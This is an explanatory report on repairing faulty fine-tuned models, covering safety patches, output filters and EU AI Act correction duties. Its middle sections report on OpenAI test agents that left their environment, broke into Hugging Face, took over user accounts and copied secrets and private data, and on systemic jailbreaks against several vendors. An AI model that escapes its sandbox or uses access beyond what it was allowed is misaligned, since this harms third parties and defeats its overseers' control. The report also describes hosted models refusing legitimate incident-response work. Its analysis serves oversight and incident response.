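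The averages also hide large differences between models. In the Llama group, the change ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 6.5. Three derivatives got worse: a programming model (−2.0), a general chat model (−1.8) and a cybersecurity assistant (−1.1). The last two had scored above the base before the patch, so they had no overall loss to recover. All four Qwen derivatives improved, but one that had lost 13.8 points gained only 0.1. According to Han and Takahashi, the patch helps most when a model has room to refuse more harmful requests, and does little when its failures have another cause. But how much fine-tuning had changed a model's weights or its safety direction did not predict the gain. Makers' published safety notes were a poor guide too, so an operator has to test each patched model.

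The patch worked less well on eight derivatives of larger models, four of which got worse. The Llama-3.1-8B group recovered only 0.6 of 6.0 points. The average for the Qwen3.5-27B group fell by 0.4, because a gain of 5.6 points on harmful requests came with losses of 7.6 on harmless ones and 2.5 in knowledge and reasoning. The models that got worse included Nvidia's safety classifier, which labels harmful content instead of holding conversations, and a programming model whose maker had altered some of its layers, so only part of the patch fitted.

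Some of the side effects may be avoidable. Han and Takahashi had calculated the direction partly from harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. When they used ordinary instructions instead, the chat model's loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5, and a Qwen derivative's gain rose from 0.2 to 2.8. They tried this on only those two models.

### How reliable are the scores?

Three AI models judged each answer, and the majority vote determined its label. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen at random between a test's two possible labels. The gain of 8.5 points on harmful requests also depends on combining their votes. On a slightly smaller set of Llama models, the largest judge's labels alone show a gain of 12.1 points, while those of each of the other two show a loss of 0.1 points.

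Han and Takahashi had a fourth AI model check a sample of the majority's labels. Its labels matched 79% of them on a test of harmful requests but only 52.5% on a test of cyberattacks, where chance alone would match about half. The patch therefore probably makes the small Llama models refuse more harmful requests, but the size of the gain is uncertain and the evidence on cyberattacks is weak. Han and Takahashi treat the exact figures as showing only the direction of the change.

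They also do not claim that the patch withstands adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps adjusting a prompt until it gets past the patched model. Their tests used fixed prompts, and they excluded attackers who have the weights. This is a large exclusion for an open model, since anyone who runs a copy can leave the patch off.

RESTA, the older and simpler method, achieved the same average gain of 2.3 points on the same Llama group, with a smaller gain on harmful requests (5.9) and a slight improvement on harmless ones (1.6). A third method, SafetyLock, made the models refuse so many harmless requests that their average fell by 2.4 points.

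### Prefix patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator's software places a *policy patch*, a sequence of 50 vectors, before every input. The patch works like a system prompt, except that training sets the vectors' values directly and they need not correspond to any words.

The patch first learns to make the faulty model imitate the answers of a safer reference model. It then learns from pairs of answers to prefer the reference model's answer to the faulty model's own. The reference model can belong to a different family, and the trainer needs only its text output.

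The patch adds 0.003% to Llama-2-7B's parameter count. It is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model, so a publisher could send it to customers much as software companies send security updates.

Arif and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of fault:

- *Toxic language.* They gave each model prompts likely to lead to toxic text and generated 25 responses to each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic response fell from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B, from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 96.7% to 12.5% for Aya-23-8B.
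- *Gender bias.* The share of sentences with gendered words such as "he" or "she" fell from about 30% to 0–1% in Llama-2-7B and two Vicuna models.
- *Harmful requests.* Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B had complied with 68–70% of 320 harmful requests, and with the patch they complied with none.

The patched models also resisted several adaptive attacks as well as the safer reference models did. But a patch can make answers less useful in ways these scores don't measure. In both published examples of the bias patch, the patched Vicuna model described the user's friend in almost the same stock sentences, whatever the prompt said about that friend.

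The patches were difficult to combine. In a separate test, the toxicity patch reduced the share of prompts with a toxic response to 43%, but the share went back to 100% when Arif and colleagues averaged that patch with the bias patch. Training one patch on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples repeated, gave 58%. A publisher that corrects several faults over a year therefore cannot assume that its patches will work together.

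Arif and colleagues trained a separate patch for each model they wanted to repair, so their results do not show that a patch made for a base model also works on its derivatives. Training each patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours. Patching the 1,000 public derivatives in the clinic example this way would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, and the publisher would need a copy of each model. The publisher has no copy of private derivatives such as the clinic's.

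### TRACE

Li and colleagues designed TRACE for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data and then host the results. It deals with the toy model's problem by training the patch on a model while fine-tuning changes it:

1. The provider simulates one small step of a customer's fine-tuning that erodes the model's safety.
2. It freezes the model and adjusts the patch until the two together are better at refusing harmful requests and still perform ordinary tasks.
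3. It repeats both steps many times, so that the patch has to work at every stage of the erosion.

The provider makes the patch once for each base model, which took about 21 minutes in the paper's tests. Adding it to a customer's model takes less than half a second, and the provider applies it at the same strength for every customer.

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B that they had fine-tuned themselves to stand in for customers' models. When the training data included harmful material, the models answered 1–20% of harmful questions safely without a patch and 94–100% with TRACE. The patched models' scores on summaries, database queries and mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores.

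In the toy model, a further test supports the explanation. Fine-tuned models gave safe answers 16% of the time when Li and colleagues trained the patch only on the original base, and 100% of the time when they trained it throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues trained the patch to refuse with a single fixed sentence and tested it on clearly harmful or clearly ordinary requests. They acknowledge that they did not try to restore the model's judgement on ambiguous requests, where over-refusal is most likely. They also left adaptive attacks to later work.

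### Strangers' models and the researchers' own

| | Safety Direction Adapter | Policy patches | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator adds | A small change to the weights | 50 vectors before each input | A small change to the weights |
| Researchers make one for | Each base family | Each model | Each base model |
| Models tested | 19 strangers' derivatives and one earlier base | Published models and the researchers' own fine-tunes | The researchers' own fine-tunes |
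| Main result on harmful requests | 8.5 points safer (small Llama group) | Compliance down from 68–70% to 0% | Safe answers up from 1–20% to 94–100% |

Only Han and Takahashi tested their patch on public derivatives made by other people, and they report by far the smallest gains. The figures are not directly comparable because the models, tests and judges differed. These derivatives may also have had less to gain, since many had lost little safety. But they may have been harder to patch, because their makers had used many different methods and sometimes altered the model's structure. The other researchers made their own derivatives and knew exactly how they had done it.

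A repair method's results can vary a lot even among models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. In tests by Li and colleagues, RESTA brought one fine-tuned Llama model to 99% safe answers and another to only 15%. Testing TRACE on the derivatives that Han and Takahashi collected would show how much of its advantage remains on models fine-tuned by other people.

None of the three papers tested a fault like the clinic's, where the model gave bad advice in reply to a reasonable question. A patient who has missed a tablet needs a correct answer, and a patch that strengthens refusal might stop the model from giving one. Adding the difference between versions 1 and 2 could in principle carry over a factual correction, but these tests of RESTA measured only safety and damage to other abilities.

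### Filtering the old derivative

A filter works however fine-tuning has changed the weights, because it checks only the text. Anthropic used one to correct Claude Fable 5 without changing the model. The clinic could use a second program to check every answer from its fine-tuned model and send a nurse any that advise taking more than the prescribed dose. If one in 20 of the model's 200 daily messages concerns a missed tablet, the nurse would see at most about ten correctly flagged answers a day.

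The publisher could write one such filter and offer it for every derivative, without having copies of them or knowing how anyone trained them. But the filter has to detect the fault, and a rule that matches "two tablets" would miss "take tomorrow's along with today's". So filters suit a narrow, well-described fault better than a general loss of safety. The clinic could use one while it fine-tunes version 2.

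### Who would install a patch?

The main objection to patching derivatives is that a patch helps only if the operator installs it. How much that matters depends on who runs the derivative.

Companies that fine-tune and host models for customers are in the best position to repair them. TRACE assumes such a company, which can patch every customer's model without asking. Customers cannot remove the patch because the company does not give them the weights. A business such as the clinic also has good reason to install a patch, because it is responsible for what its assistant tells patients, but it first has to hear about the patch and find time to test it.

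People who remove a model's refusals on purpose are unlikely to put them back. Han and Takahashi's sample included four derivatives made this way, and the patch made little difference to them (changes between −2.3 and +2.0 points). Other makers may have moved on to newer projects and stopped maintaining their derivatives.

A host that serves many public derivatives could install the family's patch on all of them without waiting for their makers. But the patch lowered the average score of seven of the 20 models Han and Takahashi patched, so installing it without testing would probably make some of the host's models worse. Han and Takahashi recommend measuring each model with and without the patch before any high-stakes release. They would accept an untested patch only for lower-stakes uses or as a stopgap until someone can test it.

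## Coordination between companies: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Even a company that holds every copy of a model may not know that it has something to correct. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested internally left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible. A week later, the two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI learned that the models were its own.

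### Two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI gave its side in a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Together they give this timeline:

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Its agents are active in Hugging Face's systems, and it doesn't notice | An intruder moves through several internal clusters over a weekend |
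| By 16 July | | Detects and contains the intrusion, and reports it to law enforcement |
| 16 July | | Publishes its notice |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about its own systems at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in its investigation and asks for help revoking them | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
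| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The first contact about the shared incident was therefore on 20 July. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai also date the first communication of any kind to "on or around" 20 July, but they may not have known about the customer enquiry. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

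OpenAI had found the credentials among files that its agents left in an account on another company's storage service. The two replaced credentials were the first sign that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned what the agents were doing inside OpenAI, and nothing then linked it to Hugging Face, according to the technical report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR and the research firm Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have examined OpenAI's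 later response less closely, and the account of it comes mostly from OpenAI.

### What would have joined the investigations sooner

Hugging Face's notice contained no hostnames, account names or other identifiers that a reader could have searched for. Leaving them out of a public notice was reasonable, because publishing them would have shown the attacker what the investigators knew. But Hugging Face could have shared them privately when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July. If it had already found the OpenAI hostname by then, asking OpenAI about it would have been enough to link OpenAI to the intrusion.

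Credentials are harder to share because they are secret, but the companies could have exchanged hashes of them. Matching hashes would have shown that two companies held the same credential without either revealing it.

OpenAI could also have searched its own network records for traffic to Hugging Face. It later used such records to trace its agents' requests to the site back to May. A search on 17 July might have found those requests, although the agents sent much of their July traffic through other companies' services, which would have made it harder to recognise.

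OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as any customer might, to ask whether it was a victim. If each company had named a security contact and they had agreed on a list of questions, OpenAI might have asked whether it was the source of the intrusion. Hugging Face's notice gave an email address for reporting security concerns, but OpenAI had none to report until 19 July.

The delay mattered most to OpenAI. Its tests kept running for three days after the public notice, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Stopping the tests on 17 July would probably have prevented that. Hugging Face spent those days not knowing who the intruder was or whether it would return.

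OpenAI had missed earlier chances through poor coordination among its own staff. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents overloaded an internal service, but the leaders of that response did not realize how significant the messages between agents were. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began.

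### Corrections that only one party could make

| Correction | Who could make it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the models | OpenAI | Blocked the test by 20 July and ended all use of the main model on 25 July |
| Closing the flaws in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Fixed them and rebuilt the affected machines by 16 July |
| Revoking Hugging Face's credentials | Hugging Face, with the companies that issued some of them | Replaced those it knew about, then began replacing others as a precaution |
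| Repairing the third-party software | JFrog | Released a corrected version |
| Checking published models for tampering | Hugging Face | Found no evidence of any |

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off. OpenAI could, and because it held all the weights, it could also stop training and using the model's derivatives. Finding every copy was still not easy. OpenAI reported that the whole model family had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

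The third-party software was Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to store software packages. OpenAI could block or remove it but needed its developer, JFrog, to repair it. The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Other businesses that run their own copies then had to install that version.

The check on published models mattered to far more people than the intrusion itself. If the agents had altered the clinic's open-weight model, anyone who downloaded it afterwards would have received the altered file. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It was more definite about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". It could not yet say whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.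 A clinic that had recorded its model's hash before July could check its own file without relying on Hugging Face.

OpenAI later filled in some of the gaps, reporting that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets on the site. The agents had also changed one private code repository, but nobody merged or released the change. Deleting the public copies does not show whether anyone else had already downloaded them.

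An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent the site unusual files as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August and then told Hugging Face privately about the rest. There was no evidence that the May attempt had succeeded, but as of September neither company's published investigation had described it in full.

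### When safeguards block the responders

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and wanted AI models to do most of the work. It first tried commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The filter that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 about two weeks earlier may have contributed to the refusals, though the older safeguards could have been enough to cause them.

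The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The records, which included live credentials, never left its systems. This turned out to be a greater advantage than expected, because one of the companies that might otherwise have received them was the source of the attack.

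Failing over to a second hosted model might not have solved the problem, because it may refuse for the same reason as the first. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and vet a capable self-hosted model before they need one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material, so the vetting should include tests on such material. The model should also run on a machine that an intruder in the main network can't reach. The clinic already runs an open-weight model, but it is fine-tuned to answer patients and is unlikely to be much good at reading attack logs. A larger model might need hardware the clinic doesn't have.

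Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded more broadly that defenders need wide access to nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes", in a post quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed a similar argument made by supporters of open models in an open letter. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), he replied that in some cases open access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the question for each model.

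Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A filter receives the same commands from attackers and responders, and if it let through everyone who claimed to be a responder, attackers would make that claim too. The incident is also some evidence for safeguards, because OpenAI had run its models without the usual ones to measure their full abilities. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task.

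*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the trade-off mathematically. When a developer restricts a model, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders 1.43. Whenever attackers are faster, the restriction gives them an advantage. The restriction may still be worthwhile, because casual attackers might never find a substitute. Commey therefore recommends measuring separately how much misuse a safeguard deters and how much legitimate work it obstructs. Hugging Face's experience was a fairly mild example of obstruction, since a substitute was already available and the company had the machines to run it.

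Providers can approve responders in advance, which reduces the obstruction without removing the safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for security work, but only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Earlier approval could have helped, but responders would still have had to send their evidence to an outside company.

### One flaw in several vendors' models

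OpenAI and Hugging Face had matching evidence and a clear division of work once they started talking. When several companies' models share a flaw, each company has to correct its own, and customers need to know which companies have done so.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that passes reports of security flaws to the companies affected, handled such a case in 2025. Its notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight AI services and another that worked on seven, each with almost the same wording across services. CERT/CC published the notice on 25 April, 50 days after it contacted the first companies.

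| Company | Notified | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | None |
| Meta | 18 March | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | None |

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the model's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice records DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although its text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. It gives the status of the other six notified companies as unknown. Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected services, but there is no record of whether or when CERT/CC notified Microsoft.

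The notice also states that various vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but it doesn't name them or describe the changes. In a machine-readable version, which security software can import, CERT Coordination Center gives a status only for DeepSeek, which it lists as known not to be affected. A program that relied on this file would therefore find no affected companies.

JFrog's customers were much better informed than the clinic, because they had a version number to look for and a list of the flaws it fixed. The clinic could not have told from the notice whether models A and B were still vulnerable, and if both were, switching between them would not have helped. The clinic would have had to try the jailbreaks on each model itself and repeat the test after later updates.

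OpenAI did send a statement about an earlier jailbreak, which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) attributed to GPT-4o alone in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). A company may be more willing to answer when a notice concerns only its own product, but two notices are too few to show this. CERT/CC also considered the April jailbreaks low severity on their own, which may have made a reply seem less urgent. The severity scale that Anthropic has since drafted with other companies could help vendors agree on which jailbreaks need a joint response.

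### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It is expanding its incident-response plan to specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

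OpenAI has connected the programs that monitor its models' written reasoning to an alert system, which aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. (Providers of the most capable models also have legal duties to report serious incidents in the EU.)

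On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. Under the new rule, a serious alert that paged someone at 12:03 should have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

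Both estimates assume that the responders would have recognised the danger. On 27 June they correctly traced the alert to a test but let the test continue. The pause rule makes this mistake less likely, because doubt now counts in favour of stopping, but it doesn't help if responders are confident and wrong.

The plan does less for other companies. It will specify who at OpenAI decides when to notify affected parties, but OpenAI has not announced a standing security contact for those parties or a procedure for comparing evidence with them. If another company reported an attack by unidentified agents, OpenAI might now discover its connection to the attack sooner through its monitoring, but the other company would still have to wait for OpenAI to contact it.

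## Who must correct a faulty model under the EU AI Act

In the Hugging Face case, the companies largely decided for themselves when to tell each other what they knew. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, turns some of those decisions into legal duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed many of the duties that matter most for correcting a fault. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance harder than expected.

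The Act covers both AI *systems*, such as the clinic's assistant, and *general-purpose AI models*, from which people build systems. Its strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, score creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Under the Act, anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name is its provider, even if nobody else uses it. The clinic is therefore both the provider and the deployer of its assistant, while each model inside the assistant has its own provider.

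### Recalling something people have downloaded

Article 3 of the amended EU AI Act defines *withdrawal* as any measure meant to stop an AI system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". *Recall* applies to systems that deployers already have, and is any measure meant to get them returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions are taken from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

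The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, but Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a *model*. This causes little difficulty with a model behind an API, but downloaded weights fit the definition of recall poorly, because a user who returns a copy still has the original, which the publisher cannot disable. The definition also refers only to deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy would fall outside it.

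Withdrawal has a similar problem because the Act gives duties to distributors of high-risk systems but has no equivalent role for distributors of models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. A request to Runway to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore probably not have bound the accounts that had reuploaded it.

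Both definitions also classify a measure by its aim, whether or not it succeeds. A publisher that deletes its download page and asks users to stop running their copies has arguably carried out a recall, even if every copy is still running.

The recitals to the Digital Omnibus acknowledge this difficulty when discussing a new ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including systems whose providers have failed to take reasonable precautions against this. If users get round the precautions, the provider should take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recitals give "open-source releases" as an example. A publisher of open weights may therefore have to do less after release than a company that offers its model through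 an API. This is defensible, since a law can't sensibly require the impossible. The recitals suggest that providers take precautions before release by cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse such requests.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55: incident reports on the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 93: Commission may ask for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
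| Article 79: national authorities may order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73: incident reports on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Articles 20, 25 and 26: correction, transfer of responsibility and deployers' duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

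The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, the AI Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus postponed them. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until then.

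Under Article 111, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The rule for older systems could discourage repairs. If replacing a faulty model counts as a significant change, a business that replaces one takes on all the high-risk duties, which it could have avoided by leaving the old model running.

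### Correcting a high-risk system

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its deployers and importers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and notify the national authority. Under Article 26, deployers that suspect such a danger must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor, as well as the authority.

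Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. If engineers restore an earlier version to see whether the fault disappears, and overwrite the faulty version in the process, they may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. But Article 20 requires immediate correction, so the provider can't wait two weeks to act. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so the provider can notify the authority within hours, save a copy of the faulty version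 and then roll back.

Responsibility for a high-risk system can also move to another company. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the clinic had bought its assistant from a software company and then set it to rank emergency patients by urgency, the clinic would become the provider and have to correct the system's faults. The software company would no longer be the provider of that system.

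The software company would still have to cooperate by disclosing the system's known limitations and ways it can fail, and by giving the clinic access for testing. It would not have to do so if it had clearly stated beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The clinic would then be responsible for correcting software that it may not be able to change.

### Correcting a general-purpose model

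The Act's rules for models mostly concern documentation. Under Article 53, a provider must keep information about its model's capabilities and limitations up to date for businesses that build systems on the model. A newly discovered fault arguably belongs in that information. But providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses *systemic risk*. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

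Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The article does not require them to tell their customers.

These duties apply throughout the model's life. The European Commission counts everything the provider does to the model after its main training run starts as part of that life. If the provider patches the model or restores an older snapshot, the result is therefore still the same model, with the same duties.

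The Commission's strongest power is under Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider comply with the documentation rules, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Open-source models are not exempt. The procedure would probably take longer than the US export-control order that removed Claude Fable 5 within hours, because providers have procedural rights and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with them.

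Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission needs to know who counts as the provider of a derivative.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

In the Commission's view, a person who modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the resulting model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

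A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token of training text. Suppose the clinic's base model has 8 billion parameters and its publisher trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The clinic then fine-tuned it with three passes through 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, for a total of 30 million tokens.

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
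- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- The clinic's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

The clinic used about 0.0002% of the original computation. To reach the threshold, it would need about 167,000 times as much training, equivalent to 5 trillion tokens.

If the clinic neither knew nor could estimate how much computation the publisher had used, a fixed threshold would apply instead. This is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The second figure is about 3.3 × 10²², still some 23,000 times what the clinic used.

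Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its provider's API may not count as the ones modifying it. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor, and in this case the provider controls them.

Almost every derivative therefore falls below the threshold at which whoever modified the model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who fine-tune models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the Commission's guidelines say that few modifications currently qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

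The Commission argues that the threshold is fairly easy to check and treats large and small models alike. It also spares small developers a lot of paperwork. One objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger, because someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with about as much computation as the clinic used to teach its model to book appointments. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and may change its approach.

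A lower threshold would do little to get faulty models corrected, though. Someone who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, but none of these duties requires them to repair a fault. Modifiers would have to reduce risks and report incidents only if their model derived from a systemic-risk model.

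The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the ground that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the provider should account for smaller modifications when it assesses its model's risks. But Article 55 does not require the provider to find or repair the derivatives.

### Where the chain breaks for the clinic

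Suppose the clinic is in the EU and its open-weight model recommends double doses because of a fault in the base model. The base model has a free and open-source licence and does not pose systemic risk.

The clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list answering routine messages or booking appointments. That could change if the clinic used it to triage emergencies, or if its advice about tablets made it a medical device that needs outside certification. In the second case, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2028.

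| Who would tell whom | AI Act duty in December 2026 | Duty later, if the assistant is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher tells the clinic | None | Only if their written agreement requires it |
| Clinic tells the publisher | None | Only if their written agreement requires it |
| Clinic tells the national authority | Probably none | Yes, if the assistant endangers health |
| Publisher tells makers of other derivatives | None | Only under similar agreements |
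| Clinic tells its patients | None | None under Articles 20, 26 or 73 |

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The clinic and the publisher would therefore need an agreement, even though the publisher does not know the clinic exists. The Act does not specify whether the licence that comes with a download could serve as one.

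The deployer of a high-risk AI system must warn the system's provider, and that provider must warn the authority, but neither has a direct duty to warn whoever made the faulty model inside the system. The clinic is both deployer and provider, so the deployer's warning to the provider has no effect.

A longer route exists for serious incidents. The clinic would report a patient's serious injury to the national authority, which must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission could then use Article 93 to ask the publisher to act. If the clinic took the full 15 days to report, another clinic's derivative that answers 200 messages a day would answer 3,000 more in that time. For medical devices, however, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, so the injury itself would come under the separate rules for devices.

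Under Article 79, national authorities could in principle act today against any AI system that endangers health. An authority can give the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system, but only after finding that it breaks the Act's rules. Few of these rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. One is the duty to make clear to patients that they are dealing with an AI system. Wrong advice about tablets may not break any of them, though other laws, including those on medical negligence, may still apply.

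### Duties under other laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, already contains the missing duty. The Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Article 13 requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. As adopted, this duty applies from 11 December 2027. For example, a company that sold a gateway product built on LiteLLM would have to report any vulnerability it found in LiteLLM to LiteLLM's developers.

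That would not help with the double doses, because the law concerns weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and the clinic's model can give bad advice without being attacked. The clinic is also not a manufacturer, because it does not sell its assistant. A similar duty in the AI Act, covering harmful behaviour as well as security flaws, would fill the gap between system and model.

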